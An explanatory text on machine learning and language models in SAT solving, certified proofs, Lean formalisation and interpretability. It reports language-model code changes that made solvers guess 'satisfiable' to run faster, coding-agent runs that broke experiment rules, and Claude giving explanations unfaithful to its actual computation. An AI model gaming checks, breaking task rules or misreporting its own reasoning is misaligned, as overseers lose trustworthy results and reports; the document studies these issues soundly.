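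On London's view, one bad route is not enough to discredit a planner with a good record, just as one failure to help a patient does not discredit aspirin. The operator should ask how often the planner fails on similar routes. POMO's average excess of 0.85 per cent on 100 evenly scattered stops doesn't show how well it would plan a route with 1,000 stops in a few towns. The record matters less when the driver can check each route individually, and most when a company has too many routes or too little time to compute a useful bound for each.

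The operator may care more about what to change than about the planner's reasons. In *Beyond Solving*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2026) train probes on a planner's activations to rank possible changes, such as which delivery to drop if the van can't complete them all. The operator then removes each of the top five candidates in turn and replans the route with an ordinary solver. If the probe ranks a delivery wrongly, the operator may miss the best one to drop, but she will know how much dropping each of the five would save with that solver.

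## Solvers that learn and still prove their answers

The neural networks that supplied lower bounds for the route planners did not need to be reliable, because a poor output could weaken a bound but not make it false. SAT solvers can also use learning without relying on it for correctness. A network can guide a symbolic solver's search or even write the proof itself, and a language model can rewrite the solver's code. As long as an independent checker tests every answer against the original formula, mistakes in the learned part waste time but do not mislead the user.

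### Advice for a CDCL solver

When a CDCL solver guesses, it chooses a variable and then a value for it. NeuroCore, from 2019, uses a network to predict which variables belong to a set of conflicting clauses. *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (2025) explains that NeuroCore periodically replaces the solver's VSIDS scores with these predictions. NeuroBack, from 2024, runs its network only once, before the search, and suggests a first value to try for each variable. This saves time, since running a network takes far longer than updating a score. *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* (Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues, 2026) counts NeuroBack among the few learned methods that have saved real time on large industrial formulas.

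As with VSIDS scores, the checker never sees these suggestions, so neither network can corrupt a checked verdict.

### A language model that splits formulas

Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Cube*, trained a small language model to make a related choice. Cube-and-conquer is a method for splitting formulas that are too hard for a single CDCL run. It picks a variable and makes two copies of the formula, one with the variable true and one with it false. A CDCL solver then works on each copy, and the program splits any copy the solver has not finished after five seconds.

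If the program splits F on a, one copy covers the rotas in which Ana works and the other covers those in which she stays at home. The solver refutes both copies. The first refutation yields the clause (not a), the second yields (a), and together they give the empty clause. Splitting on b or c would also have worked, because the two copies together always cover every assignment, but a bad choice of variable produces copies that are almost as hard to solve as F.

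The program around the model must still keep accurate records. If the model fails ten times in a row to name a valid variable, the program abandons that copy and continues with the others. It may find a solution in one of them, but it must not report "unsatisfiable" while any copy remains open. A proof log would expose such a false report, because it would lack a refutation of the abandoned copy.

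Erata and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights. They first trained it to imitate the answers of a much larger model. For the second stage, they needed examples of good and bad splits, so a search program tried up to six variables at each point. Hand-written heuristics proposed some of them, and the program picked the rest at random. It then ran a CDCL solver for one second on each copy and scored the copy as

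R = log(1 + ε + u + e) / log(1 + ε + u + e + d + c)

Here u is the number of variables whose values the split forced, e is the number of clauses it eliminated, and ε is a small constant. The solver's guesses and conflicts during that second are d and c. R equals 1 if the solver needed no guesses and met no conflicts, and approaches 0 as the search grows. If the two copies score R₁ and R₂, the split scores

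R₁R₂ + R₁ + R₂

The product is higher for even splits. Two copies that score 0.6 each give 1.56, while scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.47. Training then made the best split at each point more likely and the worst less likely.

The test set contained 100 formulas from past SAT competitions, half of them satisfiable. Each method had five attempts of 30 minutes per formula.

| What chose the splits | Average solved per attempt | Solved at least once |
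|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 42.8 | 46 |
| After imitation | 46.0 | 51 |
| After both stages | 47.4 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model from 2025 | 46.8 | 50 |
| Best hand-written heuristic | 51.6 | 53 |

The trained model matches the best heuristic over five attempts but solves about four fewer formulas in a single attempt. Erata and colleagues also ran the CDCL solver without splitting, to measure how hard the formulas were. The solver alone finished about 58 of them within 17 minutes, more than the best splitting method solved in five attempts. Splitting is meant for the 34 formulas that the solver could not finish in 24 hours, but the test gives little reason to use it on the rest. The model also accepts only small formulas, with at most 600 variables and 1,000 clauses.

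Running Qwen3-4B several times helps because its attempts differ. Two of its attempts split on the same variable first only 18 per cent of the time, compared with 86 to 88 per cent for the hand-written heuristics. The imitation stage produced this variety, although the larger model that Qwen3-4B imitated repeated its own first choice 44 per cent of the time. It is unclear why Qwen3-4B became less consistent than the larger model, and the analysis covers only the first split.

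### The model's stated reasons

The model writes a few sentences of reasoning before each choice, but these may not explain why it made that choice. For the second training stage, Erata and colleagues had a larger model justify variables that heuristics or chance had already picked, without being told whether each split was good or bad, so the training texts were rationalisations.

Of 388 texts from the trained model, 73.5 per cent mentioned how often variables occur in the formula. The model's choices are weak evidence that it used this frequency. Among its first variables, 79 per cent were in the most frequent tenth, but the figure was the same for the untrained model and 74 per cent for random choice. When the researchers grouped 2,000 texts by wording, the groups matched the five attempts, not any recognisable strategies. The texts are therefore a poor guide to what the model will do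 on the next formula. A wrong reason does no harm to a checked answer, but it could mislead an engineer who wants to improve the splits.

### Do learned heuristics work on new formulas?

Eriksson and colleagues trained networks on random formulas with 20 to 40 variables to predict a good order for trying variables. On new random formulas with up to 200 variables, the predicted order sometimes cut the solver's work by more than half, but the benefit shrank quickly as formulas grew. A network trained on industrial formulas made no significant difference on the problems of the 2024 SAT Competition. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that large formulas are too complex for the network to predict well, and that the solver's own scores soon overwrite the suggested order.

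A solver can keep a network's guidance from being overwritten by consulting the network again during the search. In *SAT-ACT*, Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) allow up to five consultations. To generate training data, they paused CaDiCaL mid-search, tried several guesses from exactly that point, and compared the work that followed each. If one guess led to fewer conflicts but another to fewer restarts, they left the pair out. On three families of generated formulas, the trained network reduced conflicts by 42, 21 and 44 per cent.

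The gain almost vanished on competition problems. Each year's set had 400 formulas. With the network, CaDiCaL solved the same number as without it for 2023, two more for 2024 and three more for 2025. For 2024, it solved four more unsatisfiable formulas but two fewer satisfiable ones.

Learned guidance also works on new formulas of the kind it was trained on, and on somewhat larger ones, but there is little evidence that it improves a modern solver on formulas in general. Researchers can't predict which kinds of formula will benefit. They don't fully understand why CDCL's ordinary scores work on industrial formulas either, so they have no theory of what a network should add. A hospital that solves similar rotas every week could find out whether a network helps by timing the solver with and without it.

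### Language models that rewrite the solver

SATLUTION, which Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) present in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, lets language models change a solver's entire code. The researchers supplied five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, and the system repeated the following loop 70 times:

1. One model studies the code and the latest results and plans a change.
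2. Another model edits the code.
3. The system compiles the new solver and runs it on 115 easy formulas. If it crashes or gives a wrong answer, the models have to repair it.
4. The solver then runs on harder formulas with known answers. A program checks every satisfying assignment, and an external checker tests a DRAT proof for every "unsatisfiable".
5. Only a solver that passes both tests runs on the 400 competition formulas from 2024, which takes about an hour on 800 machines. The results go into the next plan.

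Yu and colleagues then tested the best versions on the 2025 competition's formulas, which they had not used in development. On the same machines, their top three versions solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas, while the official winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331. The winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, was also produced by a language model improving existing code, as Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) note in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, although Yu and colleagues call their result a victory over human-designed solvers.

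Over the 70 rounds, four versions failed the checks on answers or proofs, and another 11 crashed on some formulas. In an earlier trial without fixed rules for the models, seven of 20 rounds failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Some of the models' changes made the solver stop early and predict "satisfiable", a shortcut like the counting program in the first section. Such a shortcut is fast and often right, so a system that rewarded speed without checking answers might well have kept it.

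No version that passed both tests gave a wrong verdict on the competition formulas. This is good evidence, but it covers only those formulas, so users still need to check the answers to their own formulas. It is also unclear why the final solvers are faster, because the models added more than 10,000 lines of code and Yu and colleagues found the changes too entangled to measure one at a time.

AutoModSAT gives the model less freedom. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) wrote a simple solver in which a language model may replace only seven functions, such as the one that decides when to restart the search. The system keeps a new function if it makes the solver faster on a given family of formulas. Across 11 families, the resulting solvers scored on average more than 30 per cent better than Kissat and CaDiCaL on a measure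 that combines speed with the number of formulas solved. A solver tuned for one family did not transfer well to others, as the researchers had expected. On one family, Kissat with adjusted settings did far better than AutoModSAT, mostly because the settings switched off two simplification steps that lay outside the seven functions.

Restricting the model to heuristics limits the damage it can do, because a badly timed restart can't make an answer wrong. The restriction doesn't guarantee safety, though, because a function can do more than its name suggests. One generated restart function stored data in a way that would cause trouble if several solvers ran in the same process. The same function restarts the search completely when recent learned clauses are more than 1.2 times as complex as the long-run average. The researchers can read that rule, but their only explanation for the number 1.2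 is that the model produced it.

### When no person wrote the code

A solver that people have maintained for years has authors who can say what each part is for, and users who have already run into many of its bugs. When a language model has just written a solver, its users have no programmer's judgement or long record to rely on, so they depend more heavily on the checker.

Green and colleagues had a coding agent write new solvers for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37 per solver, and accepted an answer only if it passed a check. The best solver for each family was on average five times as fast as the strongest of four competition winners, including checking time. A solver assembled from more than 100 early versions won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

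They also ran the solvers on families the agent had not designed them for. Most of the solvers quickly returned UNKNOWN. The checking software rejected answers in only seven combinations of solver and family. A bug in one of the checking tools caused the rejections in six of these. The seventh was due to an error in a solver, which could lose a minus sign when a line of the input file was very long, and so read "not a" as "a". If this happened to the first literal in the last clause of F, the solver would be working on the satisfiable formula from the first section. It might then return the rota in which Ana and Carla both work, and the checker would reject it because the original last clause forbids that.

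Checking every answer does not make the solvers reliably fast. The solver written for a family of graph-colouring problems was 14 times as fast as the competition winners on most of the test formulas. But one test formula had renamed variables and reordered clauses, unlike anything the agent had seen, and with it included, the solver's score was 10,000 times worse than the winners'. For another family, the agent found a way to write proofs quickly, but they took very long to check. Its solver scored 917 times better than the best competition winner without checking, but more than three times worse with it. A checker also does not verify claims about speed, so Green and colleagues had to read through the agents' records, where they found seven runs that broke the rules of the experiment.

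Proofs can also be the hardest part for a language model to get right. For *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write an SMT solver without any human code. The solver handles formulas about equality, such as "if x = y, then f(x) = f(y)". The first version could not process "and" and "or". The researchers had the model write a program that generated random formulas and compared the solver's verdicts with those of an established solver. This helped the model fix many bugs, including one that produced false "unsatisfiable" verdicts. The finished solver handled 7,468 benchmark problems, nearly as many as the established solvers Z3 (7,500) and cvc5 (7,494).

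Janota and Olšák also asked for a Lean proof of every "unsatisfiable" verdict. Lean accepted only 285 of 4,169 proofs (7 per cent). It never accepted a false one, and many attempts failed because Lean ran out of time or memory. The model also had trouble recording what its solver had done. For example, if either x = y and y = z, or x = w and w = z, then x = z in both cases. The model invented a step that adds this fact to the problem, which made some very slow problems almost instant to solve. The proof then also has to justify x = z, by treating the two cases separately. Until the researchers wrote out an example by hand, the model kept passing the whole argument to a Lean command that could not handle it.

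For the other 93 per cent of those verdicts, a user has only the solver's answer and its good record on tests. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* describes a similar worry about another such project, that a model may write code which "merely works on the available benchmarks". Green and colleagues' project avoided this difficulty. Their agents used a newer model and wrote solvers that logged proofs in standard SAT formats, though those formats suit a SAT solver's reasoning better than Lean suits an SMT solver's.

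### A network that writes the proof

NeuRes is a network that builds its own proof by resolution, cancelling a variable in one clause against its negation in another. In F, every pair of clauses allows such a step:

- Clauses 1 and 2 give (a).
- Clauses 3 and 4 give (not a).
- Clauses 1 and 3 give (b or c).
- Clauses 1 and 4 give (b or not c).
- Clauses 2 and 3 give (not b or c).
- Clauses 2 and 4 give (not b or not c).

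The first two results contradict each other, so a third step gives the empty clause. Starting with the other four could instead give (b) and (not b), and then the empty clause after seven steps. Both proofs are valid. *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (2025) notes that resolution can derive the empty clause if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. A network that chooses the pairs can therefore waste steps or fail to finish, but it can't prove something false.

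Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability*, built NeuRes on NeuroSAT's message passing, which gives each clause a vector of 128 numbers. The network converts clause i's vector into a query qᵢ and clause j's vector into a key kⱼ, both of them lists of numbers, and scores the pair as

Sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √128

An ordinary program rules out pairs that cannot be resolved, resolves the highest-scoring remaining pair and adds the new clause to the formula. The network then updates all the vectors, because a new clause can make an old one more useful. NeuRes proved 95 per cent of unsatisfiable test formulas with this update and 25 per cent without it. At every step, another part of the network proposes an assignment, which the program checks against the formula.

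To train the network, Ghanem and colleagues used the solver BooleForce to prove 8,000 formulas with 10 to 40 variables unsatisfiable. Training raised the score of the pair that BooleForce's proof used at each step. NeuRes sometimes found a shorter proof than BooleForce, so they began replacing the longer proofs in the training set during training. This shortened the training proofs by 32 per cent in total. On new formulas, the success rate rose from 95.2 to 100 per cent, and the average proof fell from 1.67 to 1.15 times the length of BooleForce's.

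The full version of NeuRes also trained on 8,000 satisfiable formulas. On new problems with 40 variables, it proved 99.6 per cent of the unsatisfiable formulas to be unsatisfiable and found solutions for 96.8 per cent of the satisfiable ones. NeuroSAT, trained on millions of formulas, found solutions for 70 per cent and produced no proofs. When NeuRes resolved the three best pairs at each step instead of one, it gave a proof or a solution for 99.9 per cent of all the formulas. Its proofs were then 0.57 times as long as BooleForce's, though some of the reduction may come from a clean-up that removes unused clauses.

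Requiring a certificate did not reduce accuracy. Ghanem and colleagues trained a simple classifier on NeuRes's vectors to predict the verdict without a certificate, and it was right for 92 per cent of formulas. NeuRes certified 98 per cent, even when it resolved one pair at a time.

These formulas are small, and Ghanem and colleagues acknowledge that NeuRes cannot compete with industrial solvers. A formula with 1,000 clauses has almost 500,000 pairs to consider at each step. They also ran NeuRes on formulas with up to 200 variables but report those results only for finding solutions, so it is unclear how well its proofs scale. For pigeonhole problems, every resolution proof is exponentially long, so no choice of pairs can help. NeuRes's proof shows why a formula has no solution, but nobody knows why NeuRes scores one pair above another, so those scores are as opaque as NeuroSAT's votes.

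Language models have since provided another way to learn proofs, by writing programs that generate them. About 61 per cent of the solvers in Green and colleagues' study construct a solution or a proof directly from the structure of the problem. One solver recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves that there are more rooks than the rows can hold. An engineer can read that idea in the program's code, whereas nobody can read NeuRes's ideas in its weights.

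### When the time runs out

A guided solver, a rewritten solver and NeuRes can all reach their time limit without producing an answer for a checker to test, and it is hard to know how long to wait. In the tests on unsatisfiable formulas, NeuRes had to stop once its proof was four times as long as BooleForce's, but for a new formula there is no BooleForce proof from which to set that limit.

The unfinished work can still be useful. Every clause NeuRes has derived follows from the formula, so a complete solver can add those clauses and continue from there. A cube-and-conquer program that stops early can keep the copies it has refuted and list those still open. If it had split the hospital's rota on whether Ana works and refuted only the copy in which she stays at home, the manager would know that any workable rota must include her.

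## Language models that give reasons or formal proofs

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences when asked. It generates the explanation like any other text, by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. The explanation may read like those that constraint solvers extract from their rules, but nothing ensures that it describes the calculation behind the answer. A language model can also write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a separate program then checks the proof.

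### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's explanation with its internal calculation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

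The researchers traced a different calculation, with two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other used only the last digits and what amounts to a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Claude's explanation is a valid proof that 36 + 59 = 95, but it is not faithful to how Claude computed the answer, so an engineer who believed it would mispredict Claude's errors. If Claude carried digits, it should be most reliable on sums like 31 + 52, where there is nothing to carry. If it instead picks the number closest to its estimate that has the right last digit, a poor estimate can make the answer to any sum wrong. For example, an estimate of 89 for 31 + 52 would lead to 93 instead of 83.

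Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, and separately developed its method of adding during training, without anyone describing that method.

### Tracing the calculation

The tracing method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. Single neurons in a language model tend to take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the neurons using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They labelled features from the texts that activated them. For arithmetic, they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

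For a given question, a program draws a graph of how the active features influence each other and the answer, then removes the minor connections. The graph describes an imitation of Claude that does not match Claude exactly. It also takes Claude's attention patterns as given and does not explain them.

The researchers therefore tested the graphs by intervening in Claude itself. In one example, Claude had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered Sacramento.

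The feature for 6 + 9 in Claude's last-digit table was active on a list of academic citations, where Claude was predicting the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared (1959 + 36 = 1995). Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the table, because the last digit changed to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and that even then it revealed only a small part of what the model does. Their study shows that a model's explanation can be unfaithful, but it does not measure how often that happens.

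### Reasons written before the answer

Claude explained its sum only after answering. When a model writes out its reasoning first, it can read that text while it produces the answer, as the Sudoku transformer could read its earlier placements. The text can then influence the answer, but it may still misrepresent how the model reached it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, describes a mathematical example in which Claude settled on the final number first and then worked out steps that led to it, although a reader would assume the steps came first.

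A model's stated reason is sometimes a real cause of its answer. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and upper abdominal pain, and asked Claude which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features that represented preeclampsia were active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder or bile duct disease it had also been representing.

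The wording of the two explanations does not show which one is faithful. The same problem arose with the language model that chose where to split formulas.

### A right verdict with a wrong argument

An explanation can also fail more simply, by being invalid. Suppose a language model correctly reports that the formula F has no solution, and gives this reason: "The third rule requires Carla to work and the fourth forbids it." The argument is invalid because both rules hold if Ana stays at home. If we drop the second rule, that Ben works only if Ana does, the same argument would still lead to the conclusion that there is no rota, although Ben can now work alone.

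This model would get full marks on F in a test that scores only verdicts. A stricter test would require evidence for every verdict, as the SAT Competition's Main track does. An ordinary solver can check a step of the argument by looking for a solution in which the reasons given are true and the conclusion is false. Here it would find one with Ana at home, so the step is invalid.

A model can do much better on verdicts than on proofs. The SMT solver Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote handled nearly as many problems as established solvers, but Lean accepted only 7 per cent of its proofs of unsatisfiability. Many of the other proofs failed because Lean ran out of time or memory, so a failed check does not mean the proof was wrong.

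An argument that passes the check may still be unfaithful. As with a constraint solver's explanations, this does no harm to a nurse who only wants to know whether a rota exists. The greater risk for her is that somebody makes a mistake when turning an argument written in English into clauses that a solver can check. If the model writes in a formal language from the start, its steps need no translation, but the statement of the problem still does.

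### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and a proof. In their lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain that a small program called the kernel checks the proof. The user has to trust the kernel, but the proof can come from any source, including an unreliable language model. This is like pairing a SAT solver with a proof checker, except that Lean can express almost any mathematics.

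*(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) points out that a successful check establishes the formal statement only relative to the axioms and assumptions used. An author could cheat by adding the theorem itself as an axiom or by changing a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial.

Comparator, a tool available from Lean's package site Reservoir, guards against such tricks. A person writes one file with the statement, and the model supplies another with the proof. According to the description on ecosyste.ms, Comparator checks that everything used in the statement is the same in both files and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Then it runs the proof through Lean's kernel. It builds both files in a sandbox so that code written by a model cannot damage the rest of the computer.

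Users can also check a proof with a second kernel. This is a sensible precaution because Lean has had a soundness bug (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Xena is a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

Running the check can also be a problem. Anthropic's models produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic provided.

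### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false because it covers all natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but nobody could prove it, so someone would eventually notice the mistake.

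A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The altered statement in effect requires primes p and q such that (p + q) − n = 0. The primes 3 and 3 meet this condition for every even n from 6 upwards. When n is 20, for example, Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0. The proof passed all six kernel checks he ran. In ordinary arithmetic, 3 + 3 was the wrong sum for 999,997 of the 999,998 numbers he tested.

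A Lean expert could spot either mistake by reading a few lines, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom has used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, in Lean. Understanding the formal statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the ones for the sporadic groups. The author considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, since a mistake in a definition would probably make such an intricate theorem false, but Karazoupis's example shows that a proof doesn't guarantee that the statement is right.

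Formal statements were also a weak point of OpenAI's release of AI-generated mathematics in October 2026. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the 372 results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

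A written proof may be wrong even if the formal theorem is exactly right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that a model translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They report that this affects OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up, and that its Lean version does not correspond to the written argument. The Lean proof supports the theorem independently, but a mathematician who studies the paper may be studying an argument that nobody has checked. Similarly, when Claude was asked how it had done a sum, it described a different method from the one it had used.

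Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result is about handling every possible text, so mathematicians can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code.

### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

Among computer scientists, the best-known result in OpenAI's release was a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns a simple kind of constraint problem. Suppose every employee of a hospital gets one day off a week, and each rule sets how many days one employee's day off comes after another's. For example, Ben's day off is two days after Ana's, and Carla's is three days after Ben's. If Ana has Monday off, Ben must have Wednesday and Carla Saturday. When all the rules can be satisfied at once, a program can find a solution quickly by trying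 each day for Ana and following the rules.

This method fails if even a few rules are wrong. A third rule that puts Carla's day off four days after Ana's would require Friday, which conflicts with the other two rules, so one of the three has to be dropped. With thousands of rules, the program can't determine which ones to ignore, and one wrong rule can make every choice that follows from it wrong.

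In general, the rules are equations of the form

xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p)

where p is the number of possible values, seven in the case of weekdays. The abstract that Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, published gives the conjecture's exact claim. Even if 99 per cent of the equations can hold together, it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as SAT, to find values that satisfy 1 per cent of them. The claim requires a large p, because random values satisfy one equation in p on average. With seven weekdays, guessing would already satisfy about 14 per cent.

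As Aaronson explains, the result also implies that for many optimisation problems beyond such equations, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a semidefinite relaxation, the method that researchers compared with NeuroSAT.

OpenAI published a Lean certificate with the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She looked at the paper on the night of its release, and Aaronson posted her first impressions. She found it impossible to read without help from AI. The paper relied on earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results did not rule out its approach. She had to ask OpenAI's model Astra what one central component was supposed to guarantee, and Astra assembled its answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. She could see that the proof used a completely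 new code, a redundant way of writing data, but called it "alien craziness".

So there was strong evidence that the conjecture was true, but one of the people best prepared to understand the proof could not yet explain why it was true. Philosophers had discussed this possibility since the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, but people had devised the overall argument of that proof, whereas a model had also supplied the ideas for this one.

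### How mathematicians digest such proofs

Moshkovitz spent most of the next few weeks on the proof. She worked with Astra and with several colleagues, including Khot, Johan Håstad and Dor Minzer, whom Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls a leading expert on the conjecture. By the end of October, she could present what she called her "mental map" of the proof in a two-hour lecture for specialists.

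She now describes the main innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard construction that records every possible sum of the symbols in a message. She also picked out two smaller ideas that may be useful elsewhere. One bounds a probability with harmonic numbers (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on). Colleagues can try these ideas on other problems, whereas the certificate only showed that the theorem was true.

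Formalising a proof can help people understand it. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems because he still had some doubts about the proof. A team led by Johan Commelin completed the check in July 2022. According to slides published by Lean (2026), the team used Lean as a guide to correct minor errors and simplify the proof without fully understanding it. When a model writes the Lean code, nobody has to work through the argument in this way.

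AI companies have tried different ways of involving human experts. OpenAI published its results without first having experts make them easier to follow, though its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises funding for workshops on understanding the major ones. It included summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, but Leech and colleagues object to calling the summaries reasoning traces. When one of Anthropic's models supplied the key idea for faster algorithms for two classic problems, the company paid two experts, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, to write a version people could follow before it announced the results. Aaronson sees drawbacks in both approaches. OpenAI's leaves experts racing to do explanatory work that may earn them little credit, and Anthropic's lets a company choose which mathematicians present its results.

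### Conferences that test understanding

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors for evidence that they understand their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and that such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk. The organisers also feared being overwhelmed by submissions. The two previous conferences each drew about 800, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions.

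STOC's *Call for Papers* for 2027 limits each author to five submissions and requires every author to be human. The papers are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose substantial use.

Every submission also needs a video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties involved. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes with the author visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to generate the presentation. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject even a technically strong paper because of a poor talk.

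The video tests whether at least one person can explain the result, which Lean cannot check. It is not a strong test, because an author could rehearse an explanation written by a model, and a recording does not let reviewers ask the questions that concern STOC's organisers. They describe the new rules as experiments.

In a guest post on Aaronson's blog, the theorists Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra propose a different change. They want conferences to add a track for short papers that introduce definitions, new questions or explanatory theories. Authors could supply Lean certificates instead of writing out proofs, and reviewers would ignore how hard the theorems were to prove.

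They illustrate why such work would still matter by imagining a machine, built in 1965, that could tell whether any computational problem has a fast algorithm. People would still have asked why 2-SAT has one while 3-SAT apparently does not, and would have needed a theory to answer. Reviewers in the new track would have no proofs to read, but they would still have to check that each Lean statement matches the claim in the paper.

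## What can be done after a wrong answer

A checker can expose a wrong answer, but the remedy depends on what went wrong. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to produce a staff rota. The network may return a rota that breaks a rule, or one that follows the rules but includes far too much overtime. It may report that no rota exists when one does. It may also solve the wrong problem because a clerk mistyped a rule.

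| Error | What detects it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| The solution breaks a constraint | Checking every constraint | Repair, another attempt, or a complete solver |
| The solution is valid but poor | A lower bound, or a better solution | Further search, starting from that solution |
| "No solution" is false | A solution from another attempt or solver | Treating the verdict as "unknown" and running a complete solver |
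| The encoding is wrong | Users, test cases, or a proof about the encoding | Correcting it, solving again and reviewing earlier answers |

Bugs can also lead a proof-producing solver to return an illegal rota, claim that a poor one is optimal, or falsely report that none exists. In each case the certificate fails the check. The check does not catch a mistyped rule, because the solver and the checker both use the mistyped version. This is the only error in the table that is as much of a risk for a proof-producing solver as for a network.

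### Repairing a power plan

Power grids provide some of the best-tested examples of repair. A grid operator has to decide how much each power station produces so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost, without overloading a line or letting voltages go out of range. Engineers call the accurate version of this problem AC optimal power flow. Its equations are nonlinear, so solvers such as Ipopt approach a solution in many small steps.

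GridSFM, which Microsoft released in 2026, is a neural network with 15 million weights that proposes such plans for many grids. Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour tested it on 500 scenarios for each of two artificial grids, modelled on Texas and South Carolina, in *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2026). They compared the costs of its plans with Ipopt's and checked whether the plans met the physical constraints. In the table, "imbalance" is the largest mismatch between supply and demand at any point of the grid, and "overloads" is the percentage of plans that overloaded at least one line. Cost differences and imbalances are medians.

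| Solved examples used for extra training | Texas: cost difference | Imbalance | Overloads | South Carolina: cost difference | Imbalance | Overloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 648 MW | 100% | 46.0% | 325 MW | 100% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 164 MW | 99.8% | 4.5% | 166 MW | 100% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 89 MW | 24.1% | 8.6% | 59 MW | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 57 MW | 17.9% | 1.1% | 56 MW | 100% |

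The Texas plans that came closest to Ipopt's cost still had a typical imbalance of 89 MW, compared with less than 0.001 MW for Ipopt's. Comparing costs cannot reveal this error, because a plan can look cheap when it does not supply everyone. A conventional solver had to do further work on all of GridSFM's plans before anyone could use them.

Extra training reduced the imbalance at every stage, but it did not steadily improve the costs, partly because the versions were selected on different validation sets. An engineer who retrains a network after a failure should therefore retest it on every case, not just the one that failed.

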